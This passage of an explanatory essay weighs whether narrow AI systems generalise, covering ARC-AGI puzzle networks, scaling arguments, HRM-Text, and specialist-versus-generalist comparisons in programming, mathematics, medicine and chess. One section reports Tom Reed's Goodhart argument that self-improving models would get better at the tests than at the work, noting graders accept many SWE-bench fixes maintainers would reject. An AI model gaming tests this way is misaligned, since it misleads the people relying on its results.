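The semi-private scores come from ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, published in August 2025. The drop on ARC-AGI-1 was at the high end of normal variation, and ARC Prize thought a model that had only overfitted the public tasks might have scored 10% or less. It did not consider a score of 2% on ARC-AGI-2 to be meaningful progress.

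In 2025 these results were remarkable for such small networks. Jolicoeur-Martineau lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 37.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4.9% on ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in her comparison, a custom system built on xAI's Grok 4, scored 79.6% and 29.4%. General-purpose models have improved much since then. By July 2026 the foundation had verified 98% on ARC-AGI-1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at $0.52 per task. The foundation's run of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model had cost $1.48 per task, though that included training the network.

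### Where the puzzle scores come from

A person solving an ARC task looks at the example pairs and then at the new grid. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model instead trains on each example pair separately, with an identifier for the task and for any rotation, flip or recolouring the developers applied. Over many training steps, the network learns to associate each identifier with a transformation. At test time it receives only the new grid and the identifier.

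The developers therefore have to train the network on the example pairs from the same tasks they will test it on. The answers to the test grids stay out of the training data, so this isn't cheating. But the network cannot attempt a task whose identifier it has never trained on, so someone who invents a new puzzle has to run the training again first.

ARC Prize ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see how much it matters. The hierarchy mattered little. When a same-sized ordinary transformer (the type of network used in language models) replaced the two-part network, it scored within about 5 percentage points of the original without any tuning. The original also used more computation, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

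The refinement loop mattered far more. Adding one round of refinement raised accuracy by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled accuracy. Most of the benefit seems to come from refining during training. A network trained with up to 16 rounds did over 15 points better than one trained without refinement, even when both answered in a single round.

In another ablation, ARC Prize tested how much the network gained from training on other tasks. The original training data covered 960 tasks: the 400 evaluation tasks, 400 standard training tasks and 160 tasks from a similar collection called ConceptARC. When ARC Prize trained the network on the 400 evaluation tasks alone, the score fell only from 41% to 31%. The foundation concludes that the network mostly learns a separate solution for each task it will face. But the evaluation tasks could still have helped one another. ARC Prize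 did not have time to rule this out by training a new network on each task by itself. It guessed that the result would be close to the 21% that Liao and Gu had reported for a system of that kind.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, tested a trained copy of the smaller model on the 400 public evaluation tasks. It solved 40% of them with the correct identifiers, but none with a blank or random identifier, even though the grids and weights were the same.

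The identifier is the network's only indication of which rule to apply, and a person who saw the test grid without the examples couldn't solve the task either. The result therefore shows how the network stores information about each task, not that it is bad at applying rules. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that each identifier may work as a key that retrieves a stored program, but they measured only the network's answers, not its internal workings.

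Roye-Azar and colleagues also found that the score depends heavily on voting. The standard procedure makes 1,000 altered copies of each test grid by rotating, shifting or recolouring it, has the network solve every copy, reverses the alterations and picks the most common answer. With one unaltered grid and no vote, accuracy fell from 40% to 29.25%. The loop added little accuracy during testing. Accuracy was already 38.25% after the first of the four recursion steps that the network had trained with, and 40.5% after the last. This agrees with ARC Prize's finding that most of the benefit of refinement comes from using it during training, although they studied only one trained copy of the network and one benchmark.

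### When training on one task helps with another

The drop from 41% to 31% can also be read as evidence that training on some puzzles helps with others, since the 560 extra tasks added ten points on tasks with different rules. McGovern (2025) studied this effect more closely in *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models*. He wanted to enter the Tiny Recursive Model in a competition on unseen ARC-AGI-2 tasks, where the rules allowed only about 1/32 of the computation of the model's normal training.

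McGovern first trained the network on 1,280 public tasks, which took 48 hours on four powerful graphics processors. During the competition he trained it further on the examples from the hidden tasks, and after 12,500 steps it scored 6.67%. An untrained network scores close to zero after that many steps and needs roughly 750,000 to train fully. The comparison is rough because scores are noisy, and repeated entries with small changes in procedure ranged from 3.33% to 6.67%. But noise is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

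McGovern also tested what the network had carried over. If it had learned a general set of transformations, training only the identifiers for the new tasks should have been enough, since each new identifier could select the right combination. That approach scored close to zero, and the network did well only when he retrained all of its weights. He suggests that much of the shared knowledge may be about basics such as grid sizes and colours.

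He also points out that "7 million weights" is misleading, because most of the system's storage is specific to particular tasks. Each altered version of each task has its own identifier of 512 numbers, so 1,000 tasks with 1,000 versions each need another 512 million numbers.

OpenAI Five got a similar head start from its own earlier versions. The makers of Dota 2 kept changing the game, and OpenAI kept changing the program's inputs and design. Starting again each time would have cost too much, so the team developed a technique it called surgery, meant to produce a new network that fitted the new inputs but behaved just like the old one. For example, an engineer can add an input and set its weights to zero, so that it has no effect until further training. OpenAI did this more than twenty times in ten months. It switched to a new version of the game eight days before the match against the world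 champions, which Berner and colleagues say would have been impossible without the earlier training. The old and new versions were nearly the same game, so this shows only that skill can survive small changes when engineers adapt the network and keep training it.

Some of the most far-reaching transfer from narrow training appears in models that were already broad. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 openly available language models with extra training in reasoning. Most of those that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other areas. Because the models differed in many ways, Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, training copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also did well in other areas, while those trained to imitate worked solutions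 (supervised fine-tuning) often lost general abilities.

This fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that language models forget less when they learn from their own outputs. But a controlled experiment on one model cannot show that the pattern holds for models of every size and type. The experiment is also weak evidence about single-task systems. Qwen3-14B could already write code and answer science questions before the extra training, and practice at mathematics may have taught it to use those abilities better, whereas a Go network has no such abilities to improve.

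Step 1 of the argument is therefore too strong. It holds well when a finished single-task system is given an unrelated task, since the system often cannot accept the input, but it is weaker for closely related tasks. The Schema Network handled new layouts because it had learned rules that still applied, and McGovern's network learned new puzzles faster because it had learned earlier ones. Where a network had to be retrained, people also had to supply new data and computation, and the benefit stayed within one family of puzzles or one game. The mathematics results show broader transfer, but they depend on breadth the model had gained from earlier training.

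## Whether more compute makes a narrow system general

Step 2 of the argument is that more compute will not make skill at one task carry over to others. People often put this more loosely, saying that single-task systems "don't scale", which can mean at least three things:

- Performance on the task stops rising, however much compute goes into training.
- Performance keeps rising, but the system still does only one task.
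- The method cannot make use of broader data, even if someone supplies it.

DeepMind's game-playing programs are a good test because the answer is different for each meaning.

### From AlphaGo to agents built on Gemini

AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. DeepMind then removed more and more of the built-in help.

| Program | What DeepMind removed | Games the method could learn | Games one trained copy could play |
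|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | – | Go | Go |
| AlphaGo Zero | human games | Go | Go |
| AlphaZero | tricks specific to Go | Go, chess, shogi | one of these |
| MuZero | the simulator of the rules | Go, chess, shogi, 57 Atari games | one of these |

*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), DeepMind's own account of its work on games, says that each milestone produced "more capable and general systems". That is true of the third column but not the fourth.

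The first meaning of "doesn't scale" does not fit these programs. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every earlier version of AlphaGo without training on human games. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, a bigger network with a richer training signal could play at professional level without searching ahead. Self-play also keeps giving the program more to learn, because its opponent improves along with it.

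Gwern compares OpenAI's figures for the compute used to train two systems. The language model GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second), and AlphaGo Zero took about half as much. GPT-3 could translate, do some arithmetic and unscramble anagrams, while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. The networks and training methods also differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but a factor of two in compute is very unlikely to explain why GPT-3 could do so many more kinds of task.

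The third meaning fits some of the programs. Nobody could have added text to AlphaZero's training, because its inputs were board positions and its search needed a simulator of the game. MuZero could learn from screen images without a simulator, so one network could in principle have trained on many games. Experiments with CoinRun and Procgen, video games with automatically generated levels, suggest that this kind of training can produce some breadth. Gwern reports that agents trained on hundreds of levels learned them one by one and got worse at others, whereas agents trained on thousands began to solve levels they had never seen. This breadth is modest, because the new levels still belonged to familiar games.

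DeepMind eventually got its most general game player, SIMA 2, by starting with a model that had already learned from broad data, rather than by giving MuZero more compute. SIMA 2 runs on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Like the first SIMA, it sees the screen as a player would, follows instructions in ordinary language and uses a keyboard and mouse. Neither version needs access to the game's code or trains to maximise a score. Moufarek and Bolton say that SIMA 2 plays in a human-like way across several commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim, though they give no scores.

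### One narrow objective, broad ability

Narrow training can produce broad ability, and language models are the strongest example. In the first stage of training, their only objective is to predict the next word. GPT-3 learned to do many tasks this way and could pick up some new ones from a few examples in its prompt.

Two hypothetical laboratories with unlimited compute illustrate why the data matter so much. One trains a network on chess positions, and the other trains one on all the text ever written.

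Every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss with best play. With enough compute, a network trained only on chess learns to judge all of them correctly. Its error is then zero, so further training doesn't change it. The network plays perfect chess, but it can't have learned any French, because chess positions contain no information about French.

The chess network probably would not have learned to reason in general, though this is harder to rule out than general knowledge, which it could not have learned. A network too small to memorise every position would need some compact method, such as looking ahead, which is useful for many problems. But training would reward only a version that worked on chess, and the network would have no way to take in another kind of problem.

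The second network has much more to learn. Gwern describes the stages in bits per character, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | nothing (it guesses at random) |
| about 5 | how common each letter and space is |
| 3 to 4 | which words exist, and some punctuation |
| below 3 | which words tend to appear together |
| about 2 | enough grammar for sentences to start making sense |
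| 1 to 2 | enough to sound human for a few sentences |
| about 0.7 | human-level prediction |

The later improvements are small but need more understanding. One of Gwern's examples is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream." Choosing between "he" and "she" at random adds one bit of loss, which is only about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. To avoid that loss, the model has to connect a pronoun with a name several words earlier. Later improvements are smaller still. Gwern estimates that when a model fails to account for the death of someone in a story, the loss rises by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

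Memorising the answers also becomes impractical as the dataset grows. Gwern guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so memorising is easier for a small dataset. But the internet contains far too many sums to store, so at some point the general method takes less space. This argument assumes that the network is too small to memorise all its text, so the second laboratory would have to limit its network's size even though it has unlimited compute.

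Adding objectives would not make the first laboratory's network much more general. If the laboratory also trained it to predict how many moves remain, how strong the players are and which opening they chose, the network would have four objectives but would still learn only about chess. The second laboratory gets much more breadth from a single objective because its data cover so many subjects.

Gwern did not always find this argument convincing. A model that predicted text as well as a person would have to understand a great deal, but this doesn't prove that training can produce such a model. Training might have needed more text than exists, or the network might have used all its capacity on facts and spelling. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind because predictions kept improving as the models got larger, and because it could do things GPT-2 could not.

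### What the theories of scaling predict

People who think compute is the main source of progress in AI often cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by the reinforcement learning pioneer Richard Sutton. Sutton argues that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their programs, and that general methods that use more computation keep overtaking those programs. A 2026 article on Econlib, an economics website, lists AlphaZero as evidence for his argument, since it surpassed programs built on human expertise.

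AlphaZero supports Sutton's claim about which methods win as compute gets cheaper, but that claim is narrower than step 2. One of his examples is computer chess, where brute-force search on special hardware beat programs based on human knowledge. That search made computers better only at chess, which was McCarthy's complaint about Deep Blue. Sutton could be right about methods even if no chess program ever learned a second game.

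The strong form of Gwern's scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a design that works at any size, they can simply train larger and larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on "all the tasks & data". In the weak form, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind as of 2020, researchers still have to invent the right algorithm for each part of intelligence, such as memory or planning, and scale then helps each part. Even the strong form assumes diverse experience, so it does not predict that a huge Go program will become general.

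The mathematics of scaling is also about performance on the training objective. Gwern uses this formula for GPT-3:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

The loss measures how badly the model predicts text, and C is the compute in petaflop/s-days. Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about a tenth, since 10^(−0.048) is about 0.90. The formula gives a loss of 1.73 for GPT-3 and about 1.24 for a model with a thousand times the compute. It doesn't predict which abilities the lower loss will bring. Gwern said he didn't know what a model with a loss of 1.24 would be able to do.

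More compute can also leave ability uneven. The Econlib article describes a 2026 model by the economist Joshua Gans in which scaling improves average quality but some surprising errors remain. A user who knows only the average can't tell whether the system will be reliable on a particular task, even one that looks easy. This result comes from theory rather than measurement.

*Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, suggests that an agent maximising a single reward in a rich environment could develop perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities associated with intelligence. In the paper's example, a squirrel whose goal is to get food needs perception to find nuts, memory to recall where it buried them, and some understanding of other squirrels to stop them stealing.

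In this argument, as in the two-laboratory example, how general an agent becomes depends mostly on its environment. A squirrel needs social skills because it lives among other squirrels, whereas a Go program's reward depends on nothing outside the board. So *Reward is Enough* is compatible with AlphaZero staying narrow. Silver and his colleagues also gave no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need, and an agent that needed as much as evolution did would be of little practical use.

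Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2022) that a single number poorly represents conflicting goals, such as speed and safety. Giving the agent a separate reward for each goal, as they propose, may well make it safer and easier to adjust when people's priorities change. But a Go program with several rewards would still learn only about Go, so their objection is more relevant to an agent's goals than to how general it becomes.

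### A forecast that a puzzle solver would scale

In mid-2025 a LessWrong user called testingthewaters made a forecast that depended on the third meaning of scaling. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* (2025) gave a probability of about 75% that someone would release a new language model before 1 February 2026 that met four conditions:

1. It would not adapt a pretrained transformer or distil a larger model, which means training on the larger model's outputs.
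2. It would build on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model or related research.
3. Its language ability would equal or exceed GPT-4's.
4. It would have at least ten times fewer weights than GPT-4.

The author also expected the model to keep learning while in use, so there would be almost no limit to how much it could take into account.

The forecast was based mainly on efficiency. The author estimated that OpenAI's o3-mini-high, the next model on the ARC-AGI leaderboard, had about 3,700 times as many weights as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The author thought the smaller model's efficiency advantage would amount to a new paradigm even if it shrank greatly as the network grew.

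One commenter answered that a network trained only on ARC-AGI was like an AlphaZero trained only on Go. AlphaZero had perhaps 23 million weights, so the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's 27 million was normal for a specialist. This is a strong objection, because the forecast used a specialist's efficiency as evidence of how efficient a generalist would be. A language model needs room for facts about the world, and another commenter calculated that 27 million weights would occupy only about 54 megabytes. The author agreed that a network of that size could not handle language, but expected that a larger version would.

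Others pointed out that nobody had shown the design working on language, mathematics or code. One argued that if it worked easily on language, its inventors would already have used it for that. Another said that most things don't scale. Manifold's *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released* (2025), a play-money prediction market on a narrower version of the forecast, stood at 9% at one point before the deadline. The author also became less confident in the forecast after ARC Prize reported that an ordinary transformer did nearly as well as the two-part network, but still expected the wider line of research to produce something.

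The forecast failed. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such forecasts, marked it false. The review first appeared on 2 January 2026, a month before the deadline, but nobody seems to have released a model that met all four conditions in the remaining weeks.

Sapient Intelligence (2026), the company behind the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, did announce a language model called HRM-Text on 18 May, three and a half months too late. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 1 billion weights, trained from scratch for about $1,500, and claims that it performs competitively with open models two to seven times its size. That is well short of GPT-4. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects, it scored 60.7%, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4 in OpenAI's 2023 technical report. It scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on DROP, a reading test, with 82.2% against 80.9%,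 but some of the DROP questions overlapped with its training text. On the questions with no overlap, it scored 81.1%.

HRM-Text would also have failed to meet other parts of the forecast. It can process only 4,096 tokens at once, and its weights do not change while people use it. Some of its training answers came from other language models, so it arguably breaks the rule against distillation. The $1,500 figure leaves out the cost of those models, which makes it look more impressive than it is.

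Even so, HRM-Text is evidence against the third meaning of "doesn't scale". A design first known for Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI learned a broad range of language tasks once it had broad data. Repeating the same computation many times made training unstable, so the researchers had to add new ways to stabilize it. The Tiny Recursive Model's simpler design was still unstable at 1 billion weights in one of their tests.

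The researchers also measured how much the design contributed, comparing versions that used the same amount of training compute:

| Version with 1 billion weights | MMLU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, trained to predict questions and answers | 40.6% |
| The same, trained to predict only the answers | 47.7% |
| The same, able to read the whole question at once | 53.2% |
| HRM-Text, with both changes | 60.7% |

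The design added 7.5 points, and the two changes to training added 12.6. An ordinary transformer could therefore achieve much of the same performance on the same data.

HRM-Text's weakness at programming is an even clearer sign that breadth comes from the data. According to Sapient Intelligence's model page, *HRM-Text-1B*, the model was trained without code datasets and scored in the low single digits on coding tests. After other developers trained it further on about 1 billion tokens of code, its scores rose to around 40 or 50. These were early experiments, and nobody seems to have trained a new network on the same code for comparison, so it isn't clear how much the earlier training helped.

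### Building general ability one environment at a time

Developers of general-purpose models now face a version of the same problem. The review *AI in 2025* describes how they turned from ever larger pretraining runs towards reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Each set of tasks comes in a training environment, such as a simulated office program or a collection of software bugs to fix. These environments can be as narrow as a board game, so critics ask whether today's general models are large collections of narrow skills.

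Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI systems mostly get good at the things they have a chance to practise. He cites Mechanize, a company that sells training environments, which describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. He also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who suggests that if AI companies expected their models to generalise well, they would not need to build in the skills they hope to sell.

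Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He expects a model that improves itself against tests inside a laboratory to improve more at the tests than at the work they stand for. For example, he says the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs.

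Reed thinks more compute can't solve this, because the right data don't exist for most jobs. The internet contains a lot of advice about negotiating or running a company, but few complete records of people doing these things and of how well they went. He compares training on such advice to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He says programming is an exception because the code people leave behind is the work itself. He thinks AI companies will have to get the missing data by putting their models to work in the real economy.

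Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects this kind of training to generalise. According to Reed's summary of an interview with Patel, Amodei compared reinforcement learning with the early days of language models, when training on a wide enough range of text began to produce general ability. Reed thinks the analogy is weak and says he has seen no compelling evidence for it, though he allows that he may be underestimating how well reinforcement learning generalises.

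Some evidence supports Amodei's view. The agents trained on CoinRun and Procgen needed thousands of levels before they could handle new ones, so a company with only a few hundred environments might see little transfer and wrongly conclude that there would never be any. In tests by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics also improved a model's performance in other areas. But that model already had broad abilities, and game levels resemble one another much more than jobs do.

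Patel's argument based on the companies' behaviour is weaker than it looks. A company might build an environment for spreadsheets because customers want reliable spreadsheets this year, even if it expects a later model to learn them without special help. And if transfer appears only after training on thousands of environments, the company would have to build them one at a time whether Patel or Amodei is right. A better test would be to train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, with the same total compute, and compare them on kinds of work none had practised. It would support Amodei if scores rose with the number of environments, and Reed if each copy improved only at what it had practised.

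Neither side expects one environment to be enough for general capability, however much compute a company uses. Step 2 is right about single-task systems, because extra compute helps a network learn more from its data but cannot supply what the data leave out. However, a narrow objective can produce a broad system, and a method invented for puzzles can solve other kinds of problems. Next-word prediction and HRM-Text are examples, and in both cases the breadth came from training on text about many different things.

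## Specialised and general systems compared on the same task

A system that can do only one task is still worth having if it does that task better than a general-purpose model. In February 2026, Goldfeder and colleagues, including the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, argued that specialists will usually perform better. Direct comparisons only partly support this.

### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues argue mainly from finite resources. If two systems have the same energy for learning, one can concentrate on a few tasks while the other tries to learn everything a computer could do. There are infinitely many such tasks, so the second system has almost no energy for each. They see a similar trade-off in biology, where a generalist species carries traits for many environments but never the ideal set for any one of them.

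The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't favour specialists, though advocates of specialised systems cite it. Negative transfer is a better argument for them, because it does happen when tasks compete for the same weights. Some large models send each query through only a subset of their weights, which the advocates take as evidence that specialisation works. But it could equally be a reason not to build separate specialists, if one general model can contain them.

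Their main example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. They think it very unlikely that an AI asked to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would match a specialist at predicting the shapes, unless it developed something like a specialist inside itself.

Goldfeder and colleagues reconcile this with the bitter lesson, Sutton's claim that general methods with more computation overtake programs built on human knowledge. They distinguish building knowledge of a field into a system from focusing the system on that field. As computing power grows, they expect engineers to need less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system, but they expect the system to still benefit from training on proteins. AlphaFold's history fits this view. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind published in 2024, dropped much of the machinery for protein geometry built into its predecessor,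 but it still specialised in predicting the structures of molecules.

Demis Hassabis objected to a related claim, that human intelligence is not general. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, he said the claim confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. They answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Both points seem right, but neither does much to settle whether a specialist will beat a generalist at a particular job. Hassabis was defending the use of the word "general" for human intelligence, and his own company built AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts protein structures.

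### When the generalist has more to spend

The argument from finite resources applies to systems with equal budgets, but developers spend far more on a leading general-purpose model than almost anyone spends on a specialised one. A general-purpose model also has a finite number of tasks to learn, and some of what it learns for one task helps with others.

A toy calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a specialist spends one unit of training on its task, while a generalist divides its training among 100 tasks. In some rows of the table, a fifth of the generalist's training helps with every task, as learning to read might, and each part of the rest helps with only one task.

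| Generalist's total budget | Share of training that helps every task | Training that helps with the specialist's task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.01 |
| 1 | a fifth | 0.208 |
| 10 | none | 0.1 |
| 10 | a fifth | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | none | 10 |

With equal budgets, the specialist is far ahead whether or not any training is shared. To catch up, the generalist needs a budget about five times as large if a fifth of the training is shared, and 100 times as large if none is. The calculation leaves out negative transfer and assumes that the generalist trains on the specialist's task. If the task needs data that the generalist never sees, a bigger budget doesn't help.

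Specialised systems can beat general ones built with equal resources and still lose to general ones built with more. BloombergGPT is the standard example. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained this language model, which has 50 billion weights, on roughly equal amounts of financial documents and general text. It beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, researchers found that GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance, did better on several of the same tests. Financial documents are written in ordinary language, so much of what GPT-4 had learned from other text was useful on these tests.

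### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) allows a closer comparison, because one company built both systems. The specialist, o1-ioi, began as o1, a general-purpose model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI gave it more reinforcement learning on programming problems and prepared it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils. The engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit:

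1. Split each problem into the subtasks that the judges score, and have the model write 10,000 programs for each.
2. Run the programs on test inputs that the model has generated, and group together those that give identical outputs.
3. Rank the groups, using a learned measure of quality and the programs' results on the tests.
4. Submit up to 50 programs per problem, starting with the hardest subtask.

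OpenAI compared the specialised system with o3, a later general-purpose model that used no such procedure. The first comparison used simulated contests from CodeForces, a website that rates competitors much as chess organisations do.

| System | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1807 |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
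| o1-ioi with the full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

On the six IOI problems, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, near the middle of the human contestants. If it had submitted 50 programs at random, it would have scored about 156. The gold medal threshold was about 360, and o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems under the same 50-submission limit. OpenAI generated only 1,024 answers per problem with o3 and submitted the 50 that had used the most computation.

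During training, o3 learned part of what engineers had designed by hand for o1-ioi, which is close to what the bitter lesson predicts. On hard problems, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program and used it to check the answers of a faster one.

The o3 result is best read as a newer general model overtaking a specialist built on an older one, and it doesn't show that specialising was a waste of effort. Specialising raised o1's rating by 541 points, slightly more than the 510 points between o1-ioi and o3. Most of that gain came from choosing among answers rather than from the extra training. OpenAI had also trained o3 with considerably more computation, and it reports no contest-tuned version of o3, which might have done better. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, an openly available general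 model, reached gold level at the 2025 IOI with a similar procedure of grouping and ranking answers.

### Olympiad mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved geometry problems. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) notes that this was one point short of gold. In 2025 DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, a version of its general-purpose model that explores several lines of reasoning at once, solved five problems and scored 35 points. An experimental OpenAI model did the same.

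The seven-point difference amounts to one problem, and the two contests set different problems, so the scores alone are weak evidence. The working conditions changed more than the scores. According to TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind Achieves Gold-Level Math Olympiad Performance, Matching OpenAI*, the 2024 questions had to be translated before the specialised systems could attempt them. Those systems also took two to three days. Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that Gemini read the questions and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

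The geometry specialist could attempt only problems that could be translated into its formal language. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Le and Luong, 2025) reports that the first AlphaGeometry's language could express only 66% of the olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. AlphaGeometry2 extended the language to cover 88%, but still could not attempt the other 12%. It also used the architecture of Gemini to improve its search, so this specialist already depended partly on work that Google had done for a general model.

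The 2025 winner was a general model specially prepared for mathematics. TechRepublic reports that its training included many solutions to mathematical problems and some hints for approaching olympiad questions. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares it with other versions of Gemini on a set of hard proofs, which human experts marked. The gold-medal version scored 65.7%, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think 37.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 17.6%. Much of the progress therefore came from the mathematical preparation.

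In 2026 Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score of 42, marked by the olympiad's organisers. The Straits Times' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) also reports that an investor, Deedy Das, tried the questions on four other models, which all scored 42. Three were from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and the fourth was from Axiom Math, a start-up that specialises in mathematics. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), AI agents marked these answers, so these scores are less reliable than the official ones. Even if they are correct, six perfect scores can't show which system is better.

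### Medical questions

In medicine, both sides have published studies favouring their kind of system. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared three general-purpose models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer doctors' questions by searching medical literature and writing a reply. The study used 500 questions from MedQA, which resembles the American medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench, which scores written answers against criteria set by physicians.

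| System | Kind | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | general | 96.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | general | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | general | 91.4% | 87.7% |
| OpenEvidence | clinical | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | clinical | 88.4% | 75.2% |

The gap on MedQA is small. As a group, the general models were not significantly better there, and chance could explain the difference between Claude and either clinical tool. The gap on HealthBench is much larger, but another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that the general models may also have seen some of the questions during training.

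Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that journal reviewers of the team's updated study raised the problem of contaminated questions. The researchers then added 100 questions based on real questions from physicians, and had physicians rank the answers without knowing which system wrote them. The general models won again. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, was not surprised, because general models write more fluently and the physicians were ranking whole answers.

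OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had not disclosed this. Eric Oermann, who led the team, replied that they had disclosed their interests as the journal required. The preprint's disclosures include his consulting for Google, which makes one of the winning models. A later preprint found OpenEvidence ahead instead, but Spichak reports that the company helped develop the data collection and paid the physicians who judged the answers.

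In OpenEvidence's own more recent figures, reported by TechTarget in September 2026, the company's model answered all 660 of its MedQA questions correctly, while three general models scored between 99.1% and 99.7%. The general models therefore missed only two to six questions each. The 2025 ranking is out of date, and licensing questions can no longer show which system is better.

Specialised and general systems may also be good at different jobs. Adam Rodman, a doctor whom Spichak interviewed, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, prefers OpenEvidence, partly because it gives references and has a layout that suits clinicians. References and layout wouldn't raise a score on multiple-choice questions. Nobody has yet shown that either kind of system improves patients' health.

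Specialising helped with medical images. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* describes MedGemma, which Google made by training its small general-purpose Gemma 3 models on medical data. MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images and scored only slightly lower than Gemma 3 on general tests. On questions about HIV care, *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that the largest version of MedGemma often came second, while other medical models did no better than several general ones. The study warns against attributing those models' weaker results to medical training, because the models also differed in age, size and overall ability.

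### Chess

In chess, specialised systems are still well ahead of general ones. *LLM CHESS* (2025) put the best language model it rated, OpenAI's o3, at about 758 Elo, only slightly above an average player. General models have improved since then. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had several models each play 32 games against engines of varying strength, and estimated their ratings on the chess website Lichess's scale. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201, while the median grandmaster on the site is rated 2730.

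*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that a chess network from DeepMind reached a rating of 2895 on Lichess without searching ahead. If that rating is comparable with Gemini 3.1 Pro's, the network should score about 98% of the points in games between them. Programs that do search are stronger still. In April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela Chess Zero 3444 on a computer chess rating list. That list uses a different scale, so the differences between its ratings and the Lichess ratings are meaningless.

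Bhaskar and colleagues also built QUEEN, a combined system rated 2697. It joins a network from Leela, with 240 million weights, to a small general-purpose language model with 3 billion weights and almost no chess training. New connections let the language model read Leela's internal representation of the position while it writes. The researchers trained these connections on questions such as which pieces could give check, then improved QUEEN in seven rounds. In each round, QUEEN analysed the positions that its best candidate moves led to, another language model merged the analyses into one explanation, and QUEEN trained on that explanation.

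When the researchers replaced Leela's network with a written list of the pieces and their squares, the rating of an early version of QUEEN fell from 1782 to 514, and it lost every game. The list contained the same facts about the position, but the small language model couldn't interpret them as Leela's network did, and couldn't easily learn to from the training the researchers gave it.

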